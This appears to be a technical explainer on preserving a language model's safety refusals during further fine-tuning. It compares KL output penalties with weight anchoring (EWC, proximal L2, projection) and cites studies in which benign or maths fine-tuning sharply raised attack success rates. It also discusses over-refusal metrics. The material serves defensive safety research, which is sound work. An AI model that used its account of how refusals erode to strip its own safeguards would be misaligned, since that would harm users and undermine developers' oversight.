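# Keeping a model's weights close to an aligned model, compared with penalizing changes in its outputs

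## Safety loss in further training and two ways to anchor a model

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on its weights, usually several billion numbers, which training adjusts. Developers first train a model to predict a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which will continue almost any text, including a request for bomb-making instructions. Safety training then teaches the model to decline such requests while still helping with ordinary ones. Developers often train the model again for mathematics, coding or a company's own documents, and this further training tends to make it refuse harmful requests less often.

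Two kinds of method are meant to keep the model close to its aligned state while it learns the new task. An output penalty discourages differences between the model's next-token probabilities and those of the reference model, a frozen copy of the aligned model. Weight anchoring limits how far, or in which directions, the weights can move.

### Learning and losing refusals

The simplest kind of safety training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, SFT changes the weights $\theta$ so as to reduce

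$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gives to the right token after the prompt and the answer so far. For safety, the prompts are harmful requests and the answers are refusals. Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains to score well with that second model.

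When the training data no longer include refusals, nothing in the SFT loss keeps the model refusing harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. After one pass through the data, the share of harmful requests whose answers received the worst safety grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

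Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found a much larger safety loss with much less data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples for five passes in batches of 20, which is only 25 weight updates. The share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. However, their learning rate was two and a half times the one Qi's group used, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, so the training harmed more than safety. Qi and colleagues had already found that higher learning rates and smaller batches make the safety loss worse. The size of the loss clearly depends on the training recipe, but the evidence that some loss occurs looks solid, since both groups saw it in every model they trained without a special restriction on the update.

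Choosing the training data carefully only partly prevents the loss of safety. Guo and colleagues also picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients (the weight changes they would produce in training) least resembled those of openly harmful examples. After training on these, the model still answered 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples. Fine-tuning on mathematics can also make a model less safe. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA2-7B safety training, fine-tuned it on 5,000 grade-school maths problems, and measured a 66.0% rate of harmful answers.

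An alternative to anchoring a model is to train it on refusals again. When Qi and colleagues mixed 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 22.1%, compared with 31.8% without them. Guo and colleagues instead added safety training afterwards, and ten examples brought the rate to zero in models that had become unsafe after training on 100 benign examples. That so few examples can be enough is an argument against elaborate constraints. But this training repairs the behaviour its examples cover, while an anchor is supposed to preserve behaviour for which nobody thought to write examples.

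### Scoring safety

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. For a set $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful prompts,

$$\text{ASR}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{judge marks the answer to } x \text{ as unsafe}\big].$$

The "attack" is often just the plain request. Qi and colleagues built HEx-PHI, a widely used set with 30 prompts in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies forbid.

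The judge is nearly always another model, but scoring methods vary between studies. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5 and reported the share that got a 5. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, used one small model that predicts a harmfulness score from 0 to 4 and a second that gives a yes-or-no verdict. A survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, reports that some groups just search the answer for set phrases. The difference between an ASR of 10% in one study and 20% in another may therefore come more from the judges than from the models, so ASRs are best compared within one study.

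A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so a careful test also measures over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Benchmarks such as XSTest and OR-Bench test this with harmless prompts that look dangerous. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to safety training itself, in which the model learns to refuse in response to harmless wording that appears in harmful prompts. ASR and over-refusal should be read together. One model that Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned on maths data with 10% harmful examples mixed in declined only 1.3% of harmless prompts that look dangerous, but had an ASR of 76.7%.

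### Reasoning RL and low-rank updates

Much recent capability training doesn't give the model example answers to imitate. In reasoning RL (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), the model writes its own attempts at a problem, and an automatic check gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Cho and colleagues define the objective as the expected reward minus $\beta$ times a divergence from a reference model.

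The standard example of an algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question $q$ the model samples a group of $G$ answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$; DeepSeekMath used 64. Each answer gets a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the answer's advantage $\hat A_i$. If one answer in a group of four is right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update then maximizes

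$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\Big\{\min\big[\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]\Big\}.$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the sample. Training makes tokens in right answers more likely and tokens in wrong answers less likely. Clipping removes any further gain from changing a token's probability by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$.

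The clipping does not anchor the model, because it compares the model with a copy that training refreshes every few steps. Many small, clipped steps can therefore take the model far from where it started. Only the last term, the penalty, pulls the model back toward a reference, and that reference may also move. DeepSeekMath includes an iterative version of GRPO that resets the reference to the current model at the start of each round, so from the second round on, the penalty no longer measures distance from the original aligned model.

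Both SFT and reasoning RL can change every weight, or they can use LoRA, a cheaper scheme that freezes the original weights and learns a low-rank matrix to add to each of them. In *LoRA* (2021) a frozen matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns becomes

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r\times k},$$

with the rank $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. (A fixed scaling factor multiplies $BA$.) With $d = k = 4096$ and $r = 8$, the full matrix has about 16.8 million entries, and $A$ and $B$ together have 65,536. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the aligned model.

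LoRA is already a mild constraint on the weights, since the change in each matrix can have only $r$ independent directions, but low rank alone does not preserve safety through extended fine-tuning. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the ASR with LoRA was 2.4% after 100 Alpaca examples and 44.8% after 5,000. Alssum and colleagues got their 66.0% with LoRA at rank 8.

### Output penalties, weight penalties and projection

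The output penalty measures change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the next token,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v} P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

which is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. Suppose that after a harmful request only two tokens are possible, "Sorry" and "Sure". The reference model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. After further training the model gives 0.5 and 0.5. Then

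$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.529-0.161=0.368.$$

If the model had moved only to 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence would be 0.011. The bigger shift is eight times as large but produces about 34 times the divergence, so the penalty discourages large drift far more strongly than small drift.

The divergence depends on which distribution comes first, and the same pair gives 0.511 with the trained model first. A penalty with the reference first is largest when the trained model gives very low probability to tokens that are likely under the reference, such as the opening of a refusal. With the trained model first, as in GRPO, the penalty is largest when the trained model gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the reference.

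The loss with an output KL penalty, for some chosen set of prompts $\mathcal{D}_{\text{anchor}}$, is

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{anchor}}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x))\big].$$

*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses this form on safety prompts, on the grounds that ordinary SFT on refusals teaches one target phrase and ignores the rest of the aligned model's distribution. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies the penalty only at tokens that matter for safety, so the model's predictions at other tokens can adapt to the task.

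The loss with a weight penalty compares parameters directly:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{ref}})^2.$$

If every $F_i$ equals 1, this is the proximal L2 penalty, which penalizes changes to all parameters equally. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) sets $F_i$ to the parameter's diagonal Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the model's log-probabilities on safety prompts. The penalty for changing a parameter with $F_i = 100$ is a hundred times as large as for the same change to one with $F_i = 1$. When the weight changes are small, the total penalty is roughly proportional to a KL divergence.

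Projection adds no term to the loss. It takes an update $\Delta W$ and removes part of it:

$$\Delta W' = P\,\Delta W,$$

where the matrix $P$ keeps some directions and deletes the others. Everything rests on how one chooses $P$; Safe LoRA, as Huang and colleagues describe it, derives the directions to keep from the alignment matrix, the aligned model's weights minus those of its unaligned counterpart.

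| Constraint | What it must store | What it must compute |
|---|---|---|
| Output KL penalty | The reference model, or its saved outputs on fixed prompts | A forward pass through the reference model for each new text |
| Proximal L2 penalty | A copy of the aligned weights | One subtraction and one multiplication per weight |
| EWC | A copy of the aligned weights and one Fisher value per weight | Gradients on safety prompts before training, then the same arithmetic |
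| Projection | An alignment matrix, or a projector made from it, for each constrained layer | A matrix multiplication per layer at each projection |

A plain weight penalty saves computation compared with an output penalty because it needs no forward pass through the old model, which means running text through it to get its probabilities. It doesn't save memory, since a copy of the old weights is the same set of numbers as a reference model, about 14 gigabytes for seven billion parameters at two bytes each. EWC needs another set of the same size for its Fisher values. It keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix because the full matrix would have about 49 quintillion entries.

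Much of the difference between the two methods disappears under LoRA. The frozen weights $W_0$ are already in memory, the displacement from them is $BA$, and disabling $BA$ recovers the reference model.

In full training, the memory needed for a reference model can be a practical problem. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists two sets of weights for standard GRPO, those of the current model and those of the reference. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trained a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped the KL term because the current and reference models did not fit together on its two GPUs.

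### Where anchors differ

A method can measure change in a model's weights, in its outputs, or somewhere in between. Alssum and colleagues tested one method that compares the model's last hidden states, the internal vectors from which it computes its probabilities, and another, dark experience replay, that compares logits, the raw scores that are converted into probabilities. Of these, the weights are the furthest from behaviour. Two models with quite different weights can produce nearly the same outputs, and a tiny change to certain weights can flip an answer.

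The choice of prompts may matter as much as whether the penalty applies to weights or outputs. GRPO computes its KL term on the training problems, so in a mathematics run the term covers no harmful requests and restrains refusals only indirectly. Dark experience replay uses stored harmful prompts. EWC uses its safety prompts once, to estimate the Fisher values, and a proximal L2 penalty uses none. A test that compares EWC with an output penalty on harmful prompts therefore changes both where the penalty applies and how the method uses prompts, so it can't show which difference made one method do better.

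The methods also act at different times. A penalty acts at every training step, so it can steer training toward a solution that satisfies both terms. Safe LoRA projects the update only after training has finished, so the model also loses whatever the removed part contributed to the task. However, a developer can apply it to a model somebody else trained. Projection can also act during training. In another method that Alssum and colleagues tested, whenever the task's gradient points against the gradient on stored safety examples, the algorithm removes the conflicting component before updating the weights.

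These problems become more pressing in large-scale reasoning RL, where developers often drop the output penalty first. The penalty takes memory and can hinder learning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak KL penalty, or none, can give better results in mathematics. A developer planning a very long run on maths and code with little or no output penalty might be able to identify beforehand which parameters or directions the refusals depend on, hold those fixed, and let the rest of the network change freely. This would work only if the refusals depended on a fairly small part of the weights, reasoning could improve without changing that part, and the part still produced refusals after everything around it had changed.

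## How a weight penalty approximates an output penalty

For a small enough change in the weights, the output KL penalty is a weighted squared distance between the old weights and the new ones. The weighting comes from the Fisher information, a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. EWC keeps only the diagonal of that matrix, and the proximal L2 penalty replaces the whole matrix with a single number. The three penalties are therefore successively cruder measures of the same distance as long as they all use the same prompts, which in practice they usually don't.

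### The output KL after a small weight change

Take one prompt, and let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the reference model gives to an answer $y$. Changing the weights by a small vector $\Delta$ turns this probability into $\pi_\Delta(y)$. The divergence between the two models is

$$D(\Delta)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\big[\log\pi(y)-\log\pi_\Delta(y)\big].$$

For small $\Delta$, a Taylor expansion gives

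$$\log\pi_\Delta(y)\approx\log\pi(y)+\Delta^\top s_y+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H_y\,\Delta,$$

where $s_y$ is the gradient of $\log\pi(y)$ with respect to the weights and $H_y$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. Substituting this into the divergence leaves

$$D(\Delta)\approx-\Delta^\top\sum_y\pi(y)\,s_y-\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top\Big[\sum_y\pi(y)H_y\Big]\Delta.$$

The first sum is zero. Because $s_y=\nabla\pi(y)/\pi(y)$, the sum equals $\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)$, which is the gradient of the total probability, and the total probability is always 1. Differentiating $s_y$ once more gives $H_y=\nabla^2\pi(y)/\pi(y)-s_ys_y^\top$. The first part of this averages to zero for the same reason, and minus the Fisher information remains:

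$$F=\sum_y\pi(y)\,s_ys_y^\top,\qquad D(\Delta)\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,\Delta_i\Delta_j.$$

With many prompts, $F$ is the average over them. The approximation error is of order $\|\Delta\|^3$, so it shrinks faster than the KL as $\Delta$ gets smaller. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive the same expression with the trained model's distribution first in the KL, so which distribution comes first makes no difference for small changes.

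The earlier example of "Sorry" and "Sure" gives a check of this approximation. Suppose the model has a single weight $z$, the difference between the raw scores of the two tokens. If the probability of "Sorry" is $p$, the Fisher information is $p(1-p)$, or 0.09 at $p=0.9$. Moving $p$ from 0.9 to 0.85 requires changing $z$ by 0.463, and the quadratic formula gives $\tfrac12\times0.09\times0.463^2\approx0.0096$. The true divergence is 0.0109, so the approximation is about 12% too low.

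The divergence $D$ also limits how much the attack success rate can change. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any yes-or-no property of the answer, such as whether a judge marks it unsafe, can change by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. An average divergence of 0.02 on harmful requests therefore allows the attack success rate to rise by at most 10 percentage points. But $D$ covers the whole answer, so it adds up over tokens. A divergence of 0.001 per token over 200 tokens comes to 0.2, which allows a rise of up to 32 points. This is the worst case, and the actual rise might be much smaller.

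### Elastic weight consolidation from Bayes' rule

EWC comes from a quite different starting point. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, wanted a network to learn a task B after a task A without keeping A's data. They treated the weights as unknown quantities about which the data provide evidence. If the data for the two tasks are independent, Bayes' rule gives

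$$\log p(\theta\mid\mathcal D_A,\mathcal D_B)=\log p(\mathcal D_B\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid\mathcal D_A)-\log p(\mathcal D_B).$$

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B, and the last doesn't depend on the weights. So the middle term, the posterior distribution of the weights after task A, has to contain everything the network should remember about A.

Nobody can compute that distribution for a large network. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on its peak, $\theta^*_A$. The slope at a peak is zero, so the expansion of the log-probability starts with its quadratic term:

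$$\log p(\theta\mid\mathcal D_A)\approx\text{const}-\tfrac12\,(\theta-\theta^*_A)^\top P\,(\theta-\theta^*_A).$$

$P$ holds the second derivatives of the loss on A. Near a minimum, the Fisher information approximates them, with the advantages that it needs only first derivatives and its quadratic term is never negative. Kirkpatrick and colleagues kept only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which gives the EWC penalty as written earlier, with $\theta^*_A$ as the reference weights and a factor $\lambda$ in front.

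The penalty acts like springs that hold the weights at their old values, with stiffer springs for the weights that matter most to A. The tutorial *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)* (2021) writes the penalty with the full Fisher matrix, which makes the match with $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$ easy to see. The developer tunes the factor $\lambda$, which isn't in the strict derivation, where the amount of data for A would set the scale.

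For a safety-trained chat model, the KL derivation is a better justification than the Bayesian one. The Bayesian derivation assumes that the old weights are at the peak of a posterior for task A, but a model that has gone through pretraining, SFT and RLHF is not at the peak of any simple posterior for its safety data. The KL derivation doesn't need this assumption, because the divergence from the old model is always at its minimum, zero, at the old weights.

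Equating divergence from the reference with loss of safety requires a further assumption. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two are equal if the aligned model's answers already match the ideal distribution exactly, a condition the paper describes as idealized. Without it, the KL divergence on safety prompts still measures how much the behaviour has changed, including any change for the better.

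### The proximal L2 penalty as equal importance for every weight

Ordinary weight decay adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights and so pulls each of them toward zero. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, pointed out that this makes little sense when training starts from weights that already contain useful knowledge. Working on image classifiers, they moved the centre of the penalty to the starting weights $w^0$:

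$$\Omega(w)=\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|w-w^0\|_2^2.$$

L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point", is the proximal L2 penalty. It can be read as a Gaussian prior over the weights, centered at $w^0$ with the same variance for every weight. If every Fisher value in EWC equals the same constant $c$, the EWC penalty becomes L2-SP with $\alpha=\lambda c$.

In training, the penalty subtracts a fixed fraction of the accumulated displacement at every step. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, use an update of this form, which they call anchored weight decay:

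$$d_{t+1}=(1-\alpha\lambda)\,d_t+\alpha\,\hat g_t.$$

Here $d_t$ is the displacement from the starting weights after $t$ steps, $\hat g_t$ is the direction that improves the reward, $\alpha$ is now the learning rate, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the anchor. If $\alpha\lambda=0.01$, each step removes 1% of the current displacement.

A network with two weights shows what the single constant loses. Let

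$$F=\begin{pmatrix}100&0\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix}.$$

A step of 0.1 along the first axis gives a KL of $\tfrac12\times100\times0.1^2=0.5$, which is a large change in behaviour. The same step along the second axis gives 0.00005, which is too small to notice. The L2 penalty is identical for both, so a developer who sets it strong enough to protect the first weight will also restrict the second, which could have moved freely to learn the new task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found this on handwritten digits, where an equal penalty on all weights preserved much of the old task but left the network too constrained to learn the new one well.

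Plain L2 distance is the right measure when updates point in random directions. Springer and colleagues show that the expected KL from a random update of length $\eta$ is about $\eta^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)/2n$, where $n$ is the number of weights and $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $F$. The only property of the update that affects this value is its length. (In the two-weight example, a step of 0.1 gives 0.25, the average of 0.5 and 0.00005.) With billions of weights and only a few sensitive directions, a random update would hardly ever do much harm. But training updates are not random, and the safety losses from training on small benign datasets are far larger than this calculation suggests.

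### The choice of prompts

$F$ is an average over prompts, so it depends on which prompts are used. A weight may have a large effect on the answers to geometry problems and almost none on the answers to requests for malware. For small changes, each penalty has the form $\tfrac12\Delta^\top M\Delta$ up to a scale factor. The penalties differ in how much of the Fisher matrix $M$ includes and in which prompts that matrix is computed on.

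| Penalty | Matrix $M$ | Prompts behind $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output KL on the training problems, as in GRPO | Full Fisher matrix | Mathematics or code |
| Output KL on replayed safety prompts | Full Fisher matrix | Harmful requests |
| EWC for safety | Diagonal of the Fisher matrix | Harmful requests |
| Proximal L2 | Multiple of the identity | None |

Suppose the matrix with entries 100 and 0.01 belongs to mathematics prompts, and the values are reversed on harmful requests. A step of 0.1 along the second axis adds 0.00005 to the KL term in GRPO, but it would add 0.5 on replayed safety prompts. If the reward favours this step even slightly, the penalty on mathematics prompts will do almost nothing to prevent it, while EWC with safety prompts will penalize it heavily. The weight penalty protects refusals much better in this example because it is ten thousand times larger for this step, and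 that difference comes entirely from the choice of prompts.

EWC approximates a KL penalty on replayed safety prompts. The KL penalty includes the interactions between weights that EWC drops, and it stays accurate when the weights change a lot. Given the same safety prompts, it should therefore preserve the old behaviour at least as well as EWC. EWC's main advantage is that training doesn't have to run those prompts again.

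A KL penalty on mathematics prompts will still protect refusals from weight changes in directions that affect both refusals and mathematics answers. The protection depends on how much the Fisher matrices for the two kinds of answer overlap. Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured such an overlap in a small network that learned to classify digits with shuffled pixels. When two tasks differed only slightly, they depended on similar weights throughout the network. When the shuffling was severe, the tasks used largely separate weights in the early layers but still shared weights near the output. Results from such a small network are weak evidence about language models, but if the pattern carried over, the KL term in a mathematics run would protect the last layers more than the first ones.

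### From a KL limit to a weight limit

The quadratic expansion also makes a limit on the KL into a limit on the weights. Zhu and colleagues consider a single update $\Delta$ during reasoning RL. Suppose that it changes the model's outputs by a KL of at most $K$, and that $F$ has a curvature of at least $\mu$ in every direction available to the update. Then, for small $K$,

$$\|\Delta\|_2\le\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}\,\big(1+o(1)\big),$$

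where $o(1)$ stands for a correction that vanishes as $K$ does. The core of the proof is one line. The expansion gives $K\ge\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$, up to a cubic remainder, and the assumption on $\mu$ gives $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta\ge\tfrac12\mu\|\Delta\|^2$. The rest of the proof keeps the remainder under control.

Zhu and colleagues argue that such a limit exists even in RL without a KL penalty, because clipping keeps the change in token probabilities small at each step. They found that the KL stayed bounded in a run with DAPO, a GRPO-like method that relies on clipping alone.

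The tightness of the bound depends on the assumed value of $\mu$. With $K=0.0001$ and $\mu=100$, the update can have a length of at most 0.0014. With $\mu=0.01$, the limit is 0.14, a hundred times longer. Zhu and colleagues did not measure $\mu$ for their models because they judged that measuring curvature directly would take too much computation for models that write long chains of reasoning. According to their own theory, RL updates favour directions of low curvature, where $\mu$ is small and the bound is loose. A later section covers which directions the updates take.

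The bound is even weaker as a safety guarantee, because its KL is measured on the training prompts. If the largest curvature on safety prompts is $\lambda_{\max}$, the safety KL can reach $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\|^2$, which becomes $\lambda_{\max}K/\mu$ after substituting the weight bound. With $\lambda_{\max}=100$, $\mu=0.01$ and $K=0.0001$, the safety KL can be as large as 1. By Pinsker's inequality, this allows the ASR to rise by up to 71 points.

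The limit also applies to each step separately, and a training run has thousands of steps. A thousand steps with a KL of 0.000001 each add up to a KL of about 0.001 if their directions are unrelated. If they all point the same way, the total distance is a thousand times that of one step, and the KL, which grows with the square of the distance, reaches 1.

### Where the approximation fails

The quadratic approximation is inaccurate for large changes. In the "Sorry" and "Sure" example, lowering the probability of refusal from 0.9 to 0.5 takes a change of 2.2 in $z$. The quadratic formula gives a divergence of 0.217, but the true value is 0.368 with the reference first and 0.511 with the trained model first. The formula also gives 0.217 for an equal change in the other direction, which raises the probability of refusal to 0.988, but the true divergence is only 0.127 with the reference first.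 A weight penalty is the same for both changes.

Safety can change more suddenly than either formula. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work that describes a "safety basin" around an aligned model's weights. The attack success rate stays low inside the basin and jumps at its edge. This jump can happen even while the KL divergence rises smoothly. For example, if "Sorry" and "Sure" are the only likely first tokens, a model that always picks the most likely token switches from "Sorry" to "Sure" when the probability of "Sorry" falls from 0.51 to 0.49. A weight penalty could therefore hold the model at a constant, seemingly small distance from the aligned weights and still leave it just outside the basin.

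The safety basin can also shrink during fine-tuning. Bach and colleagues scored its width by adding random changes to the weights in 100 directions and averaging how far the attack success rate stayed below 100%. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct scored 78.5 before fine-tuning. It scored 48.8 after training on 3,000 benign examples with unusually large gradients, and 65.5 after training on 3,000 with mid-sized gradients. A distance that was safe at the start of training may therefore not be safe later. The test uses random directions, though, and a training update can leave the basin after a much smaller change to the weights than a random one.

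**The diagonal estimate.** Take two weights whose effects on the output overlap:

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If one weight goes up by 0.1 and the other down by 0.1, their effects nearly cancel, and the quadratic KL is 0.001. If both go up by 0.1, the effects add, and the KL is 0.019. EWC uses only the two 1s on the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, so its penalty is 0.01 in both cases. That is ten times too large for the harmless change and about half as large as it should be for the damaging one.

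The error can be much worse in a big network. Suppose refusals depend on one direction spread evenly over a million weights, and the Fisher matrix is otherwise zero. Each diagonal entry then holds a millionth of the total curvature, so EWC's penalty for moving along that direction is a million times too small. Since the diagonal entries are all equal, EWC is equivalent to the proximal L2 penalty. If refusals depended on a few individual weights instead, the diagonal would capture them well.

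The first possibility is a real worry, because the Fisher matrix for refusals seems to have few dominant directions. Guo and colleagues estimated the matrix separately for each module of a Llama model and looked at its 64 largest eigenvalues, which measure the curvature along its main directions. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of these 64 for refusals and 27% for science questions. We can't tell from this whether the top direction is spread over many weights or concentrated in a few.

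Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their diagonal estimate by adding random noise to the weights of a network that played the Atari game Breakout. The network tolerated noise better when they put most of it on weights with low Fisher values, so the diagonal clearly contains some information about which weights matter. They also added noise only to weights whose Fisher values implied no effect on the output. The score should not have changed, but it fell as much as with the first kind of targeted noise. They concluded that the method was overconfident about which weights didn't matter. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018) reports considerable gains in accuracy from including interactions between weights, particularly over long sequences of tasks.

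Even the diagonal of the Fisher information is harder to compute than it looks. By definition, it averages squared gradients over the answers that the model itself would give, as van de Ven (2025) explains in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*. Many implementations instead use one fixed correct answer per input, which yields the empirical Fisher. Some popular software libraries also sum the gradients of a whole batch before squaring. Two examples with gradients of +1 and −1 on the same weight then cancel to zero, although the weight matters for both.

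Van de Ven compared the variants on a sequence of five small image tasks. EWC reached an accuracy of 84.9% with the exact Fisher values and 84.6% when he computed them exactly on only 500 examples. The empirical version reached 83.3%, the batched one 83.4%, and training without EWC 69.5%. The shortcuts also change the scale of the penalty. On an easier task, the batched version needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one, so a developer who copies $\lambda$ from someone else's experiment may get almost no protection.

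The Fisher information is close to zero when a model is almost sure of its answer, as with a near-certain refusal. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, trace this to the gradient of the loss in a classifier's final layer. For each class, the gradient contains the factor $p_k-y_k$, the predicted probability minus the correct one. When the model is right and confident, this factor is near zero for every class, so EWC leaves the weights behind that answer almost unprotected.

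A well-trained refusal is such an answer. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.999, the Fisher value in the two-token example drops from 0.09 to 0.001. This is accurate locally, since a small change in $z$ would make almost no difference to the output, but it penalizes larger changes far too little. Moving the probability of refusal from 0.999 to 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.024 by the quadratic formula, while the true KL is 0.685, 29 times as much. The empirical Fisher makes the penalty weaker still. With "Sorry" as the fixed correct answer, it equals $(1-p)^2$, or 0.000001, a thousandth of the true Fisher value.

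Guo and colleagues gave a model extra safety training on about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, and the top eigenvalues of the safety Fisher matrix fell to roughly a hundredth of their former size across most layers. They interpret this as a flatter and more stable safety geometry. But they computed the matrix with refusals as the fixed correct answers. More confident refusals may therefore explain the drop, since they would shrink the matrix even if the weights mattered as much as before. The flatness did not make the model robust, because fine-tuning on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate from 0 to 59.6%.

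To fix this, Liu and Chang reverse the sign of all the raw scores before computing the importance values. The model's confident answer then becomes its least likely one, so the gradient is large and the weights that produce the answer get high importance values. In the two-token example, the factor rises from 0.000001 to 0.998. They report clear improvements over EWC on image classification and on models that answer questions about pictures, though safety training is a different setting. The reversed values are also no longer Fisher information, so the penalty no longer approximates the KL. Adding a constant to every Fisher value would be a simpler way to set a floor, and it amounts to mixing EWC with the proximal L2 penalty.

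An output KL penalty on safety prompts doesn't need this fix. It compares the current probabilities with the original ones at every step, so it starts to penalize the change as soon as refusals become less certain.

EWC computes its Fisher values once, at the start, but curvature can change during training. Guo and colleagues measured the curvature again after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples. In the last layer, the top eigenvalue for refusals had risen 11.2-fold in the matrix that writes the layer's result back into the main data stream, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. In the middle layers, the curvature for refusals kept falling. EWC values from before the fine-tuning would therefore most severely understate the effect of further weight changes on refusals in the last layer, where Guo and colleagues locate the loss of refusals.

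A developer could recompute the Fisher values periodically. The model may already have drifted by then, in which case the new values would describe how to preserve the drifted model's answers to harmful requests. Recomputing works only if it happens before the model's behaviour has changed much.

### Updates that bend toward sensitive directions

If a handful of directions carry most of the sensitivity of refusals, one might hope that training for mathematics simply never goes there. Springer and colleagues argue that this hope is unsafe even when the first updates do avoid those directions. The reason is that the gradient of the new task changes as the weights move. They write the path of the weights under continuous gradient descent as

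$$\theta(t)-\theta^*=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g+O(t^3),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights $\theta^*$, $\nabla g$ is the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, and $t$ is training time. The first term can be entirely at right angles to the sensitive directions while the second points straight into them.

A made-up loss with two weights shows how fine-tuning can change a weight that has no gradient at first. Let $a$ be a weight that helps with mathematics and $s$ a weight that refusals depend on, and let the fine-tuning loss be $-a-0.1\,as$. Both weights start at zero, where only $a$ has a gradient. As $a$ grows, the second term gives $s$ a gradient too. At time $t$, $a$ is about $t$ and $s$ is about $0.05\,t^2$. If the Fisher information of $s$ on safety prompts is 100, the safety KL is about $0.125\,t^4$. It is 0.008 at $t=0.5$ and 0.125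 at $t=1$, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

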